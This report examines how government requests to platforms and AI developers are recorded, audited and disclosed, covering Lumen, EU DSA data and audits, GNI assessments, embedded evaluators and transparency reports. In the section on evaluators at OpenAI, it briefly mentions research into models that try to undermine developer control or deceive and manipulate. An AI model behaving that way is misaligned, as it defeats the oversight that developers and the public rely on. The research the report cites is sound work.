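Like X, YouTube, Reddit and Automattic are marked by Lumen as not currently sending it requests. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has paused its submissions for a privacy assessment. Automattic's absence matters more than its size suggests, because it used to send Lumen the government requests it received.

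Nobody has shown that X stopped sharing requests with Lumen to hide its compliance rate. Cost doesn't convincingly explain the decision either, since Holland understood that Twitter's process was largely automatic. Whatever the reason, X was free to stop just when its copies had become most useful. A company that changes its sharing policy can also apply the change to notices it has already shared, so even the existing record may shrink.

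Gaps like these can mislead researchers. Someone who searches Lumen for Indian orders that X received in 2024 will find few or none, however many India sent. A change in the number of notices from any country may reflect a company's decision about sharing them with Lumen, so anyone comparing years has to check first which companies were contributing.

### The European Union's compulsory database

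Since September 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required large platforms to send the European Commission a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. The Commission publishes these statements in its DSA Transparency Database. Each statement records the type of restriction, the law or company rule behind it, the category of content and whether software made the decision.

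In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed about 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. At that rate, the platforms submitted more records in two weeks than the total number of notices Lumen had collected in over 20 years, although a single Lumen notice can name thousands of web addresses.

But the EU database holds the company's explanation, not the government's order. The Act does not require a statement of reasons when a platform removes illegal content on a formal order from a national authority. In a case like the London police's drill request, the statement would cite the platform's own rule on threats. It might record that somebody reported the video, but it would not include the police email, the video or the video's address, so an outsider could not judge whether the stated reason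 fitted.

Requiring platforms to report has not guaranteed good data either. When Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports, they found many inconsistencies, with X's data the worst. They also found that the database's categories did not always suit what platforms needed to report. In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the format leaves platforms a great deal of discretion. A platform can file a statement that describes a removal in general terms.

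Both sets of findings come from the database's first months, and platforms may have improved since then. But better statements of reasons would still not reveal what an official had asked for. The Kashmir investigation depended on the wording of Indian notices and the accounts they named, and a statement of reasons supplies neither.

### An archive of requests about AI models

A request to change an AI model usually doesn't identify a post or page to remove, but the request itself may still be a document. If a ministry writes to a developer about the model's answers about the king, the developer could publish the letter and its own reply. It could also publish a regulator's order or an official's note of a meeting. Testers would then have the exact wording of the request and the dated record they now lack.

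Publishing the original wording of requests would also reveal patterns that categories hide. If three agencies wrote to a developer in the same month, one complaining of inaccuracy, one of harassment and one of a risk to public safety, a transparency report would list three seemingly unrelated concerns. Anyone who read the letters might notice that all three concerned answers about the same strike.

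Developers would face Lumen's problems with privacy and dangerous detail in a slightly different form. A letter asking that a model not explain a new software flaw might describe the flaw, so the developer would have to remove that passage or wait to publish the letter until engineers had fixed the software. The developer could publish a complaint about false claims concerning a private person without the person's name, much as Google does with defamation complaints. The developer would also have to confirm that each letter came from the official named on it. Lumen cannot authenticate the notices it publishes, and the forgeries Volokh documented show that people will send fake documents to a company that does not check them.

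The Missouri attorney general's letters and India's advisory would fit in such an archive, but both were already public. An official who wants to keep a request quiet can make it by phone. That leaves no document to publish unless the developer writes down what was said, and then the public has only the developer's account.

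## What have independent audits been able to check?

An auditor with access to a developer's staff and files could check the developer's account of an official's phone call, but would find it harder to tell whether the developer had left other calls out of its records. Technology companies already give outsiders access to their files in three settings: the Global Network Initiative's assessments of its member companies, the European Union's mandatory audits of large platforms and, more recently, evaluations inside AI companies.

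### The Global Network Initiative's assessments

Companies that join the Global Network Initiative (GNI) commit to its principles on free expression and privacy, which cover how they respond to government demands. An outside assessor reviews each company every two to three years, following the procedure in the *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024).

The company picks an assessor accredited by the Global Network Initiative (GNI), then negotiates and pays the fee. Either may write the first draft of the report, but the assessor must verify the company's answers and is responsible for the final text. A task force of GNI members questions both and votes on a preliminary finding, with the company excluded from the vote. GNI's board then decides whether the company is "making a good faith effort" to implement the principles and is improving over time. Only board members used to have access to the assessments,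 but according to the *GNI Annual Report 2024*, a wider committee of members now takes part.

The assessor reviews the company's policies and a few cases, typically eight. GNI suggests choosing four that concern specific government requests, two about expression and two about privacy. For each case, the assessor reads the original documents and interviews people who dealt with it. Civil society groups and other members from outside the industry can propose cases, but the company and the assessor make the final choice. If they reject a proposed case, the assessor must list it in the report and explain why.

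That rule makes it harder for a company to avoid an embarrassing case that outsiders already know about, but it doesn't help with requests they have never heard of.

In the 2021–2022 round, assessors examined 88 cases at 11 companies, held 114 interviews and read thousands of pages of documents, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). About ten interviews per company are enough to learn how a company usually makes decisions. But Google alone has counted almost half a million government removal requests since 2011, and an average of eight cases per company, chosen because they are instructive, cannot show how often a company departs from its policy.

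For companies with earlier assessments, GNI's timetable for the current round also leaves out six or twelve months starting in October 2021. Assessors may take cases from those months only as an exception. The London police first emailed Meta about the drill track in January 2022, during the excluded period.

#### Confidentiality and legal privilege

Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and a company may withhold documents to protect users' privacy, trade secrets or legally privileged communications with its lawyers. Privilege matters a great deal because lawyers often decide how a company responds to a government. The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that claims of privilege had limited what assessors could see. Assessors must now state whether they had enough access and describe any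 withholding that materially affected their work.

The company reviews the draft twice and can have confidential information removed before other members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) read it. It can also keep any non-public information out of GNI's annual report. The public therefore sees much less than the assessor did. GNI's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), the public report on the 2021–2022 round, gives each company three to five pages of findings. GNI later published summaries of some of the cases, which it calls a sample of the full set (*GNI Releases Case Studies from the Fourth Assessment Cycle*, 2024).

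The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Reports* explains that GNI combines cases and makes some anonymous so that companies can keep resisting excessive demands. A government that read how a company had narrowed its last order might make the next one harder to narrow. But a reader who cannot tell which government made a demand, or which company received it, cannot compare the case with a transparency report.

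#### Conclusions and criticism

The first GNI assessments to examine individual cases found Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in compliance, according to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. The latest published results cover Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom, which completed assessments in 2025. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes mostly praise and advice about organisation. For example, GNI recommended that Zoom set up a human rights function under a senior manager, and that Wikimedia write standard procedures so that it responds consistently to different governments.

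These recommendations may improve how the companies handle demands, but the public learns little from them about what any government asked for. GNI also publishes results late. It released these in November 2026 and will report on the 2026 assessments, which include Microsoft's, in 2027.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member, resigned in October 2013 after Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. It objected that US secrecy rules prevented member companies from telling it what the government was demanding of them. Assessors face the same problem, because they cannot evaluate a demand that the company is legally barred from mentioning.

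GNI asks whether a company's policies require "detailed records of all incoming government requests" and whether they cover demands made through third parties. It also asks how the company responds when a government refuses to put a demand in writing. These are good questions for detecting jawboning, but none of GNI's questions requires the assessor to compare the company's records with the totals in its transparency report, or to check whether staff recorded every request.

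GNI has begun to apply the process to AI. Anjum notes that the 2025 assessments also looked at how companies respond to government interventions in AI. Google and Meta develop language models, so one of the eight cases an assessor chooses could be a government request to change a model's answers.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, often a large accounting firm. Unlike a GNI assessor, the auditor has a legal right to access the data and premises it needs. It must give an opinion on whether the company has met each of its obligations under the Act. The company must publish the report but may remove confidential information.

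Most platforms fail. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts the results of the first two rounds:

| Round | Audit reports | Negative | Positive with comments | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 | 19 | 1 (Snapchat) | 1 (Stripchat) |
| 2024 | 19 | 18 contained negative conclusions | Wikipedia was the only service without one | |

The 2025 round should have covered 23 services, but the reports on Temu and XNXX did not appear with the others. Failing a single obligation is enough for a platform to receive a negative overall opinion, so a platform that sends users incomplete notices can get the same overall result as one that ignores most of the law.

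The opinions on individual obligations are more informative. According to the audit firm KPMG, auditors in the 2025 round gave negative opinions most often on the duty to notify people promptly about decisions on their complaints and how to challenge them, doing so in 43% of reports. KPMG also lists transparency reporting as a difficulty that recurred from the year before. That could equally mean wrong figures, late publication or missing categories, so it is not evidence that platforms are hiding government orders.

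Auditors were more lenient on the Act's broadest obligations, Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to free expression. In the first round, most opinions on these articles were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative ones. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) explains that auditors checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment, linked each risk to a stated remedy and kept its paperwork broadly in line with the law, all of which a platform could do and still misjudge the risks. Auditors gave no opinion on these obligations for four providers under investigation by the European Commission, which were among the platforms that regulators doubted most.

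The audits partly cover government orders, because platforms must report how many they receive from authorities in EU countries. An auditor can check the published number by rerunning the platform's database query. This would catch a counting error, but not an order that staff never entered in the database. No auditor is known to have collected orders from the authorities that issued them and checked whether the platform had counted them.

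Even that test would miss orders from governments outside the EU and requests made under a platform's own rules, such as those from the London police.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

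METR had been working inside Anthropic since August, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it depends less on Anthropic than an auditor paid by the company would.

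Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

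That right would be valuable in an audit of government requests. If a developer removed the details of a ministry's letter, readers would at least know that something important was missing, much as Lumen's placeholder pages show that a hidden request exists.

METR has also compared a company's public report with its private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. An evaluator could likewise check a transparency report against the developer's internal log of requests.

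In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. METR itself had disclosed the social ties, and its willingness to disagree publicly about the early warning threshold is some evidence of independence. The point about authority is harder to answer, since a developer could end an evaluator's access just as X ended its submissions to Lumen.

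#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and discussions with employees.

Apollo has placed six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

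Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

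None of the announced assignments at OpenAI or Anthropic includes government requests. OpenAI's assessors examine alignment (whether models behave as their developer intends), safeguards and monitoring, while METR's published work at Anthropic concerns risks from increasingly capable AI. An evaluator studying safeguards might come across an official's request to change one, but would not be assigned to look for others.

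Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims that developers make about safety. The same kind of evaluation could cover government influence. If a developer claimed that "our report lists every government request to change our models this year", the evaluator would have to look for a request the report left out.

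### The problem of completeness

GNI assessors, platform auditors and embedded evaluators would all find it easier to confirm a listed request than to discover an unlisted one. If an auditor picks 60 entries from a developer's log and finds a letter behind each, the auditor has shown that those 60 are genuine. But no sample from the log, however large, can include a letter that nobody logged. To find omissions, the auditor has to start with evidence of requests from outside the log and check whether each one was logged.

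#### Sampling internal messages

The auditor could search the company's email for messages from government addresses, identify those that asked for a change to a model, and draw a random sample of them. If a share *p* of these requests is missing from the log, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one unlogged request is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share missing from the log | Sample of 8 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 |
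|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 34% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 83% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If 5% of the emailed requests were missing, a sample of eight, the usual number of cases in a GNI assessment, would probably include none of them, even if the auditor chose the cases at random. If a random sample of 60 turned up no omissions, the auditor could say with about 95% confidence that no more than 5% were missing. No sample can show that none are missing. One request from a president's office may matter more than a hundred routine ones, so the auditor should read all the messages from senior officials and sample only the rest.

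The search would still miss phone calls, deleted messages and conversations on personal devices. The auditor could look for some of these by working backwards from the model, for example by picking recent changes to the developer's rating guidelines and asking who proposed each one and why. If a policy manager had asked for more caution about a king the day after meeting his ambassador, the auditor would have reason to ask about the meeting.

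#### Interviewing staff

Interviews can reveal requests that left no written trace. The auditor would need to speak to the lobbyists, lawyers and policy staff who deal with officials, and to the engineers who change the models. Interviewing them separately would help, because each may know only part of what happened. For example, an engineer may remember an urgent change without knowing that a minister had called a lobbyist to ask for it.

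Employees forget things, however, and may be reluctant to embarrass their employer. Financial auditors partly address this by asking managers to sign a statement that they have handed over all relevant records. A similar statement about government requests would not prove that the log was complete, but a manager would take a greater personal risk by signing a false one than by staying silent.

#### Comparing the log with government records

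An auditor can compare a developer's log of government requests with the government's own records. Suppose the log contains 100 requests from one ministry, and the ministry's files contain 60, of which 48 also appear in the log. The log therefore includes 80% of the requests in the ministry's files. If it includes the same share of all the ministry's requests, the true total is about 125, and about 25 are missing from the log. The auditor can identify 12 of those from the ministry's files, but the other 13 or so appear in neither record.

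The estimate assumes that requests in the ministry's files are no more likely than others to be in the developer's log. But both sets of records probably include formal letters and leave out quiet phone calls, so the true number of omissions is likely to be higher than the estimate.

Government records can also be wrong, as the London police's first count of drill music requests was. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, authorities that order a platform to remove illegal content must send a copy of the order to a national coordinator. An auditor with access to those copies could check a platform's count without relying on the platform. No comparable record exists for requests to change AI models, and a government that wants to hide its influence is unlikely to open its records.

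#### Protecting whistleblowers

If an official makes a request by phone and only two or three employees hear about it, an auditor may learn of it only from one of them. Employees would need a way to report such requests to someone outside the developer's management, such as the auditor or a regulator, and protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. The auditor could then look for the change the employee described, without naming the employee or treating the allegation as proven.

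Employees might still keep quiet if they could be prosecuted for breaking a secrecy order, or if they thought the government's request was reasonable. An engineer who trained a model to be milder about a king might not know that an official had asked for the change, and would then have nothing to report.

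## What do AI developers and governments disclose now?

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish counts of government requests for information about users, such as who used a chatbot or what a user typed. Neither company publishes a count of government requests to change a chatbot's answers. Government agencies have not released figures on these requests either, even in response to freedom of information requests.

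### Requests for user data

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 non-content requests, 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests from governments between January and June 2026. A non-content request, such as a subpoena, is for details like a user's name, email address or payment information. A content request, such as a search warrant, is for the text or files that users put into the service or got out of it. In an emergency request, officials ask OpenAI to release data because someone may be killed or seriously hurt.

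OpenAI received only 37 requests in the first half of 2024 and 71 in the second.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total grew more than twentyfold, but many more people were also using ChatGPT by 2026, so the total per user may not have risen. OpenAI's willingness to comply seems to have changed little. The company disclosed data in response to 65% of requests in the first half of 2024 and 68% in the second half of 2025. In the later period, it disclosed data for only one of ten emergency requests.

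Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received 20 non-content requests and two content requests, and provided data in nine of these 22 cases. It also received seven requests to preserve data while an agency obtained a legal order. It had received no requests in the first half of 2025 and one in the second half of 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic report US national security requests separately, because the government allows them to give only a range. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which reports these figures a year late, received between 0 and 99 in 2024. Because both ranges include zero, readers cannot tell whether either company received any. Ranges like these would be even less informative for requests to change a model, since a single request could affect every user.

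A count of requests also may not show how intrusive each one is. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a US case in which investigators asked OpenAI to identify a user from prompts the user had shared with an undercover officer. Abdalla considers that request appropriately limited, but police could use the same technique to identify everyone who had asked a chatbot how to organise a protest. That could appear in a table of totals as one request, just like a subpoena for one person's email address.

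These reports show that developers can log official requests, sort them and publish the results twice a year. OpenAI has a dedicated portal for officials. But OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests applies to officials "requesting information about users". It doesn't describe what OpenAI would do if a ministry asked it to change ChatGPT's answers.

Anthropic has drawn the same boundary. The "Legal Requests" section of its transparency page, updated on 23 July (Anthropic, 2026), covers only requests for data. The page has more detail on how Anthropic enforces its rules on users. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of child abuse material. The page does not disclose whether any government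 asked for a rule.

AI companies that also run platforms or cloud services publish more, but mostly about those services. The Oversight Board notes that Google, Meta and X release some information about government requests to remove content. Microsoft received 166 law enforcement requests for data from business customers' cloud accounts in the first half of 2024, and had to provide information in 48 cases. These figures do not show whether any of the data came from conversations with an AI model.

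### Orders about content in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some AI services to report government orders about content and user data. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, a catalogue of customised chatbots called GPTs, the company's developer forum, and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI received no orders from authorities in EU countries during 2025.

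That zero covers only legally binding orders under two articles of the Act, one on illegal content and the other on information. An order against illegal content has to identify specific items, so a ministry would have difficulty using one to make ChatGPT gentler about a king in general. The zero also excludes orders from governments outside the EU and any request without legal force.

Even for user data, the zero is ambiguous. OpenAI counted 309 requests for user data worldwide in the second half of 2025 alone. It did not break them down by country, so readers cannot tell whether no EU authority sent any, or some did and OpenAI did not class their requests as orders under the Act.

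Moderation prompted by an informal government request could be reported under a misleading label. OpenAI labels moderation "own-initiative" if it did not follow an order or a notice (a complaint sent through the reporting channel that the Act requires). If an official phoned OpenAI about a customised chatbot that mocks the king, and OpenAI removed the chatbot from its catalogue, the removal would count as own-initiative because the call was neither an order nor a notice.

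Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, from May to December 2025. Its overview does not give the number of government orders because Anthropic puts its figures in separate templates, which it says do not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

According to the overview, Anthropic and its web search provider block illegal web addresses, much as a search engine does, and can count what they block. Anthropic also describes how it trains Claude to avoid harmful content, but presents this as background, separate from the moderation it has to report. The template would therefore cover a government order to block a web page in Claude's search results, but not a government request to change how Claude writes about the page's subject.

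### Model specs, system prompts and notices

Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with its developer's model spec. Suppose a developer promises in its model spec that its model will treat all politicians alike, but the model writes protest flyers against one president and refuses to write them against another. Testers can show that the model departs from the published policy, but they can't show why.

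Specs, the documents that describe how AI models should behave, differ in how specific they are. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic calls its own a constitution and uses it in training, during which human reviewers also assess Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, the constitution contains core ethical principles that Claude learns to apply through its own reasoning instead of memorising a list of banned topics. A general principle can be more useful to the model than a list but harder for outsiders to check. If Claude became more cautious about a king, the only relevant text in the constitution might be a sentence about avoiding harm, and the change could have come from how reviewers applied that sentence.

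A published system prompt is a more concrete disclosure. Anthropic includes system prompts in its developer documentation, and xAI began posting Grok's on GitHub in May 2025. If a developer keeps every dated version, a tester can see when a sentence about the king appeared and compare the model's answers before and after. Such a record might have shown whether a new instruction caused America.gov's overnight change on the 2020 election. It would not reveal changes to the model's weights or to a filter outside the prompt.

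None of these documents reveals whether a rule came from a government. Developers write them to tell a model how to behave and users what to expect. An instruction not to insult royalty works the same way whether a lawyer, a safety researcher or an ambassador proposed it, so the developer has no practical reason to include its origin.

Some disclosure about origins may happen in private. A US agency that buys a model can ask what the vendor changed to comply with other governments' regulations, but the public doesn't see the reply.

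Developers can also disclose interventions through notices to users. In June 2026 Anthropic decided to tell users when it refuses a request or reroutes it to a different model. Without such a notice, a user who unknowingly receives an answer from a weaker model may blame the subject or the wording of the question. But a user who knows that a safeguard intervened may still not know who wanted it. The Oversight Board recommends that notices also identify any legal restriction, company policy, formal government request or informal pressure behind a refusal, along with the country concerned.

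For a refusal learned in training, a developer would first have to work out which of many examples had caused it.

The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose on each subject. "No entry" means the company's main transparency page does not list the subject.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| User-data requests | 794 in January–June 2026 | 22 in July–December 2025, plus 7 to preserve data |
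| Government orders about content | None from EU authorities in 2025 | EU figures in separate templates, for parts of Claude.ai |
| Model spec | Model Spec | Constitution |
| Published system prompts | No entry | In its developer documentation |
| User notice of refusals | No entry | Decided on in June 2026 |
| Requests affecting training | No entry | No entry |

### Earlier attempts to adapt platform reporting

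Soon after chatbots became popular, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed transparency reports for AI in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wanted companies to define each type of harmful output, such as defamation, bad medical advice or child abuse images, estimate how often it occurred by checking a small sample of conversations, and assess how well their countermeasures worked. They did not discuss government demands.

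Narayanan and Kapoor thought that companies hosting an openly downloadable model should report on it, because its developer cannot see how people use it. That makes sense for harmful outputs, but the developer would have to report government influence in training, because a host has no way of knowing what a ministry asked the developer to do before release.

In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues drew more directly on the experience of platforms. They noted that platforms usually divide their reports into legal requests for information, legal takedown requests, intellectual property, and enforcement of their own rules. They admired the best reports for gathering information in one place, organising it consistently, and giving readers context. To fix three faults, they wanted outsiders to choose the contents, reports to be comparable between companies, and companies to explain how they calculated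 each figure.

Bommasani and colleagues kept these six principles in their proposed Foundation Model Transparency Reports but replaced the four parts. For the contents, they used 100 indicators from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring system for AI companies. Of these, 32 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 35 cover its distribution, use and effects.

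Platform reports had a separate part for takedown requests, but this structure has none. One indicator covers whether a developer discloses a summary of government inquiries about its model, but a summary can be very brief. The proposal did not call for a count of requests to change a model's behaviour, or for a record of the stage at which the developer made each change. The omission is understandable, because few public examples of such requests existed in early 2024. India's complaint about Gemini, for instance, dates from that February.

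*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 of the 23 companies its researchers contacted. They scored each company on a revised list of 100 indicators, awarding one point for each sufficient disclosure. Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected the information themselves, using AI agents to help with the search. They then gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices.

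IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may reflect the new indicators, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta were all in a middle group that averaged 36. The Index did not score Microsoft.

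Companies that released a model's weights were not necessarily open about how they made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered their leading models for download, but they averaged only 30.

The 2025 edition's new indicators cover how companies acquire data, how people use models and how companies monitor them. A few of the indicators could reveal government influence indirectly. One covers the instructions a company gives to people who produce training data, which might include an instruction to be careful about a king. Another covers why a company processes its data. A developer might answer that it removed some documents to satisfy a regulator, but it could instead answer "to improve quality", which might also be true.

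Even a very high total score does not establish that a company discloses government requests, because it can fail five indicators and still score 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to reach the top. If so, adding one indicator on government requests would put little pressure on them, because they could skip it and lose only one point.

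### What government agencies have disclosed

Outsiders can also ask governments directly, as the Oversight Board did successfully with the London police in the drill music case. In 2026 it asked about AI and learned far less. EconoTimes' *AI Chatbot Influence Requests May Leave No Public Record, Board Member Says* (2026) reports that the Board cited records requests involving 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Every agency either declined to give information or said that no relevant records existed.

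In a commentary on 8 December, Board member Afia Asantewaa Asare-Kyei called the relationship between governments and AI companies a "black box". EconoTimes does not report how many agencies declined and how many had no records, although the two replies mean different things. The five countries also do not include China or the United States, whose governments made most of the publicly known attempts to change models' answers.

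An agency that has had plenty of contact with AI companies can still refuse a request for information about that contact. *Freedom of Information request* (2026) contains the reply from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to someone who asked about its dealings with companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The requester wanted to know how often in 2024 and 2025 Ofcom had asked the companies for users' prompts or models' answers, how often it had asked for their models to produce or not produce particular information, and how often the companies had complied. The letter does not name the requester, so it may or may not be one of the 16 replies that the Board cited.

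Ofcom refused the request because of the cost. British law allows it to turn down a request that would take more than 18 hours of work, valued at £450. Ofcom said the question covered meetings, emails and formal demands, and that staff in several teams might hold the information. It also said it had met several companies that the question might cover.

This reply doesn't show that Ofcom asked anyone to change a model, since a regulator responsible for online safety has many ordinary reasons to meet AI companies. But it does suggest that Ofcom had no central list of requests about models' outputs. With such a list, it could probably have answered at least the questions about numbers within 18 hours.

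A "no records" reply is harder to interpret than a refusal, even though it sounds more definite. The agency may never have contacted an AI company, an official may have made a request by phone and written nothing down, or a different agency may have made the request. For example, India's technology ministry publicly issued its advisory on AI models in 2024, so another Indian agency could truthfully reply that it had no records even though the national government had tried to influence models.

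The search may also have missed relevant records. Staff who look for "requests to change AI outputs" could miss a file labelled "child safety meeting" or "election preparedness", and messages on a personal phone may never reach the agency's files. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DHS says Noem has no Truth Social DMs. That sounds like BS*, a requester describes asking the US Department of Homeland Security for Kristi Noem's direct messages on Truth Social, a social network where she posted regularly as homeland security secretary. The department replied that a "comprehensive review" had found none. The requester doubted this but could not disprove it.

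Narrower questions might get better answers. The successful request to the London police covered one force and one kind of contact over a single year. Ofcom similarly suggested asking about a specific organisation over a shorter period. But requesters would mostly be guessing which company and period to choose, because there is no published record of government requests to AI developers.

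## How could government influence on training be recorded and reported?

Platforms' takedown form would not suit requests to change a model's training, because the developer doesn't remove any items it could list or count. If people ask a model about a king a million times a year, one change to its training could alter a million future answers.

The effect can also spread to other countries, later models and other companies' products. A developer may reuse this year's fine-tuning examples in next year's model, after people have forgotten why they were written. The Oversight Board notes that social media companies increasingly use language models to moderate posts. If a moderation model had learned to class mockery of a king as harassment, a platform could remove satirical posts without receiving a takedown demand, and its report on government requests would not include those removals.

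Several causes can produce the same refusal, so a developer also has to keep separate records of the government's request, the developer's own change to training, and the measured effect on outputs. Any of these can occur without the others.

### Proposals from the Oversight Board and the Global Network Initiative

In July 2026 the Oversight Board recommended that developers publicly disclose government requests that affect their models' output and explain how they responded. The disclosures would cover training, fine-tuning and pre-release review, with recurring disclosures after release. Including pre-release review is sensible because a regulator that can delay a launch has strong leverage over the developer at that point.

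The Board also wants each developer to publish a policy on government demands that conflict with international human rights law. For example, a developer might state that it will apply a law against insulting royalty only in the country that passed it, much as platforms withhold a post in a single country. Readers could then tell whether a particular response followed the developer's usual practice.

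Both recommendations are based on the United Nations' guiding principles for business, under which companies should look for ways to honour human rights when local requirements conflict with them. The principles also cover harm that a company is linked to through its business relationships. The Board infers that developers should help companies that build on their models understand when government pressure has influenced the models' answers. It suggests doing this through standardised documents such as model cards.

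The Board's report has two versions of its recommendation on user notices. Under both, notices would name the jurisdiction and the restriction, but the summary covers informal pressure, while the closing chapter mentions only legal restrictions. A developer following the closing chapter would not have to tell users about jawboning, such as a minister's phone call.

The Board doesn't define what counts as one request, list what a disclosure should contain or set a timetable.

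The Global Network Initiative discussed the same problem on a call with its members and outside experts, which Abdalla described in November 2026. The call dealt with AI models that companies host themselves, and participants talked about how difficult it is to respond to demands to restrict "AI content or functionality". Including functionality is useful because a government could, for instance, ask a developer to stop its model from translating into a minority language without objecting to any particular answer.

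Speakers at the initiative's earlier meetings had predicted more specific demands. Prabu and Ross (2024) report in *GNI ALF 2024 on Global Dynamics in Govt Demands of Tech* that Alex Warofka of Meta expected governments to demand that models stop criticising them. He thought companies would have to rethink how they resist, because on social media the content clearly comes from a user. A developer has to defend sentences that its own product wrote, rather than argue as a platform can that it is protecting a customer's speech. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Annual Learning Forum 2025* reports that a year later Miranda Sissons, Meta's director of human rights policy, said takedown orders about AI were likely to compel companies to change how their models behave.

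At the 2024 meeting, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, described a less visible route, in which governments influence the benchmarks and evaluations that developers use to judge whether a model is safe. She called these processes opaque, which makes restrictive influence hard to identify and resist. For example, a government agency might help write a safety test that penalises disrespect for national institutions. A developer that trains its model to pass the test may change thousands of the model's answers without any official requesting those changes.

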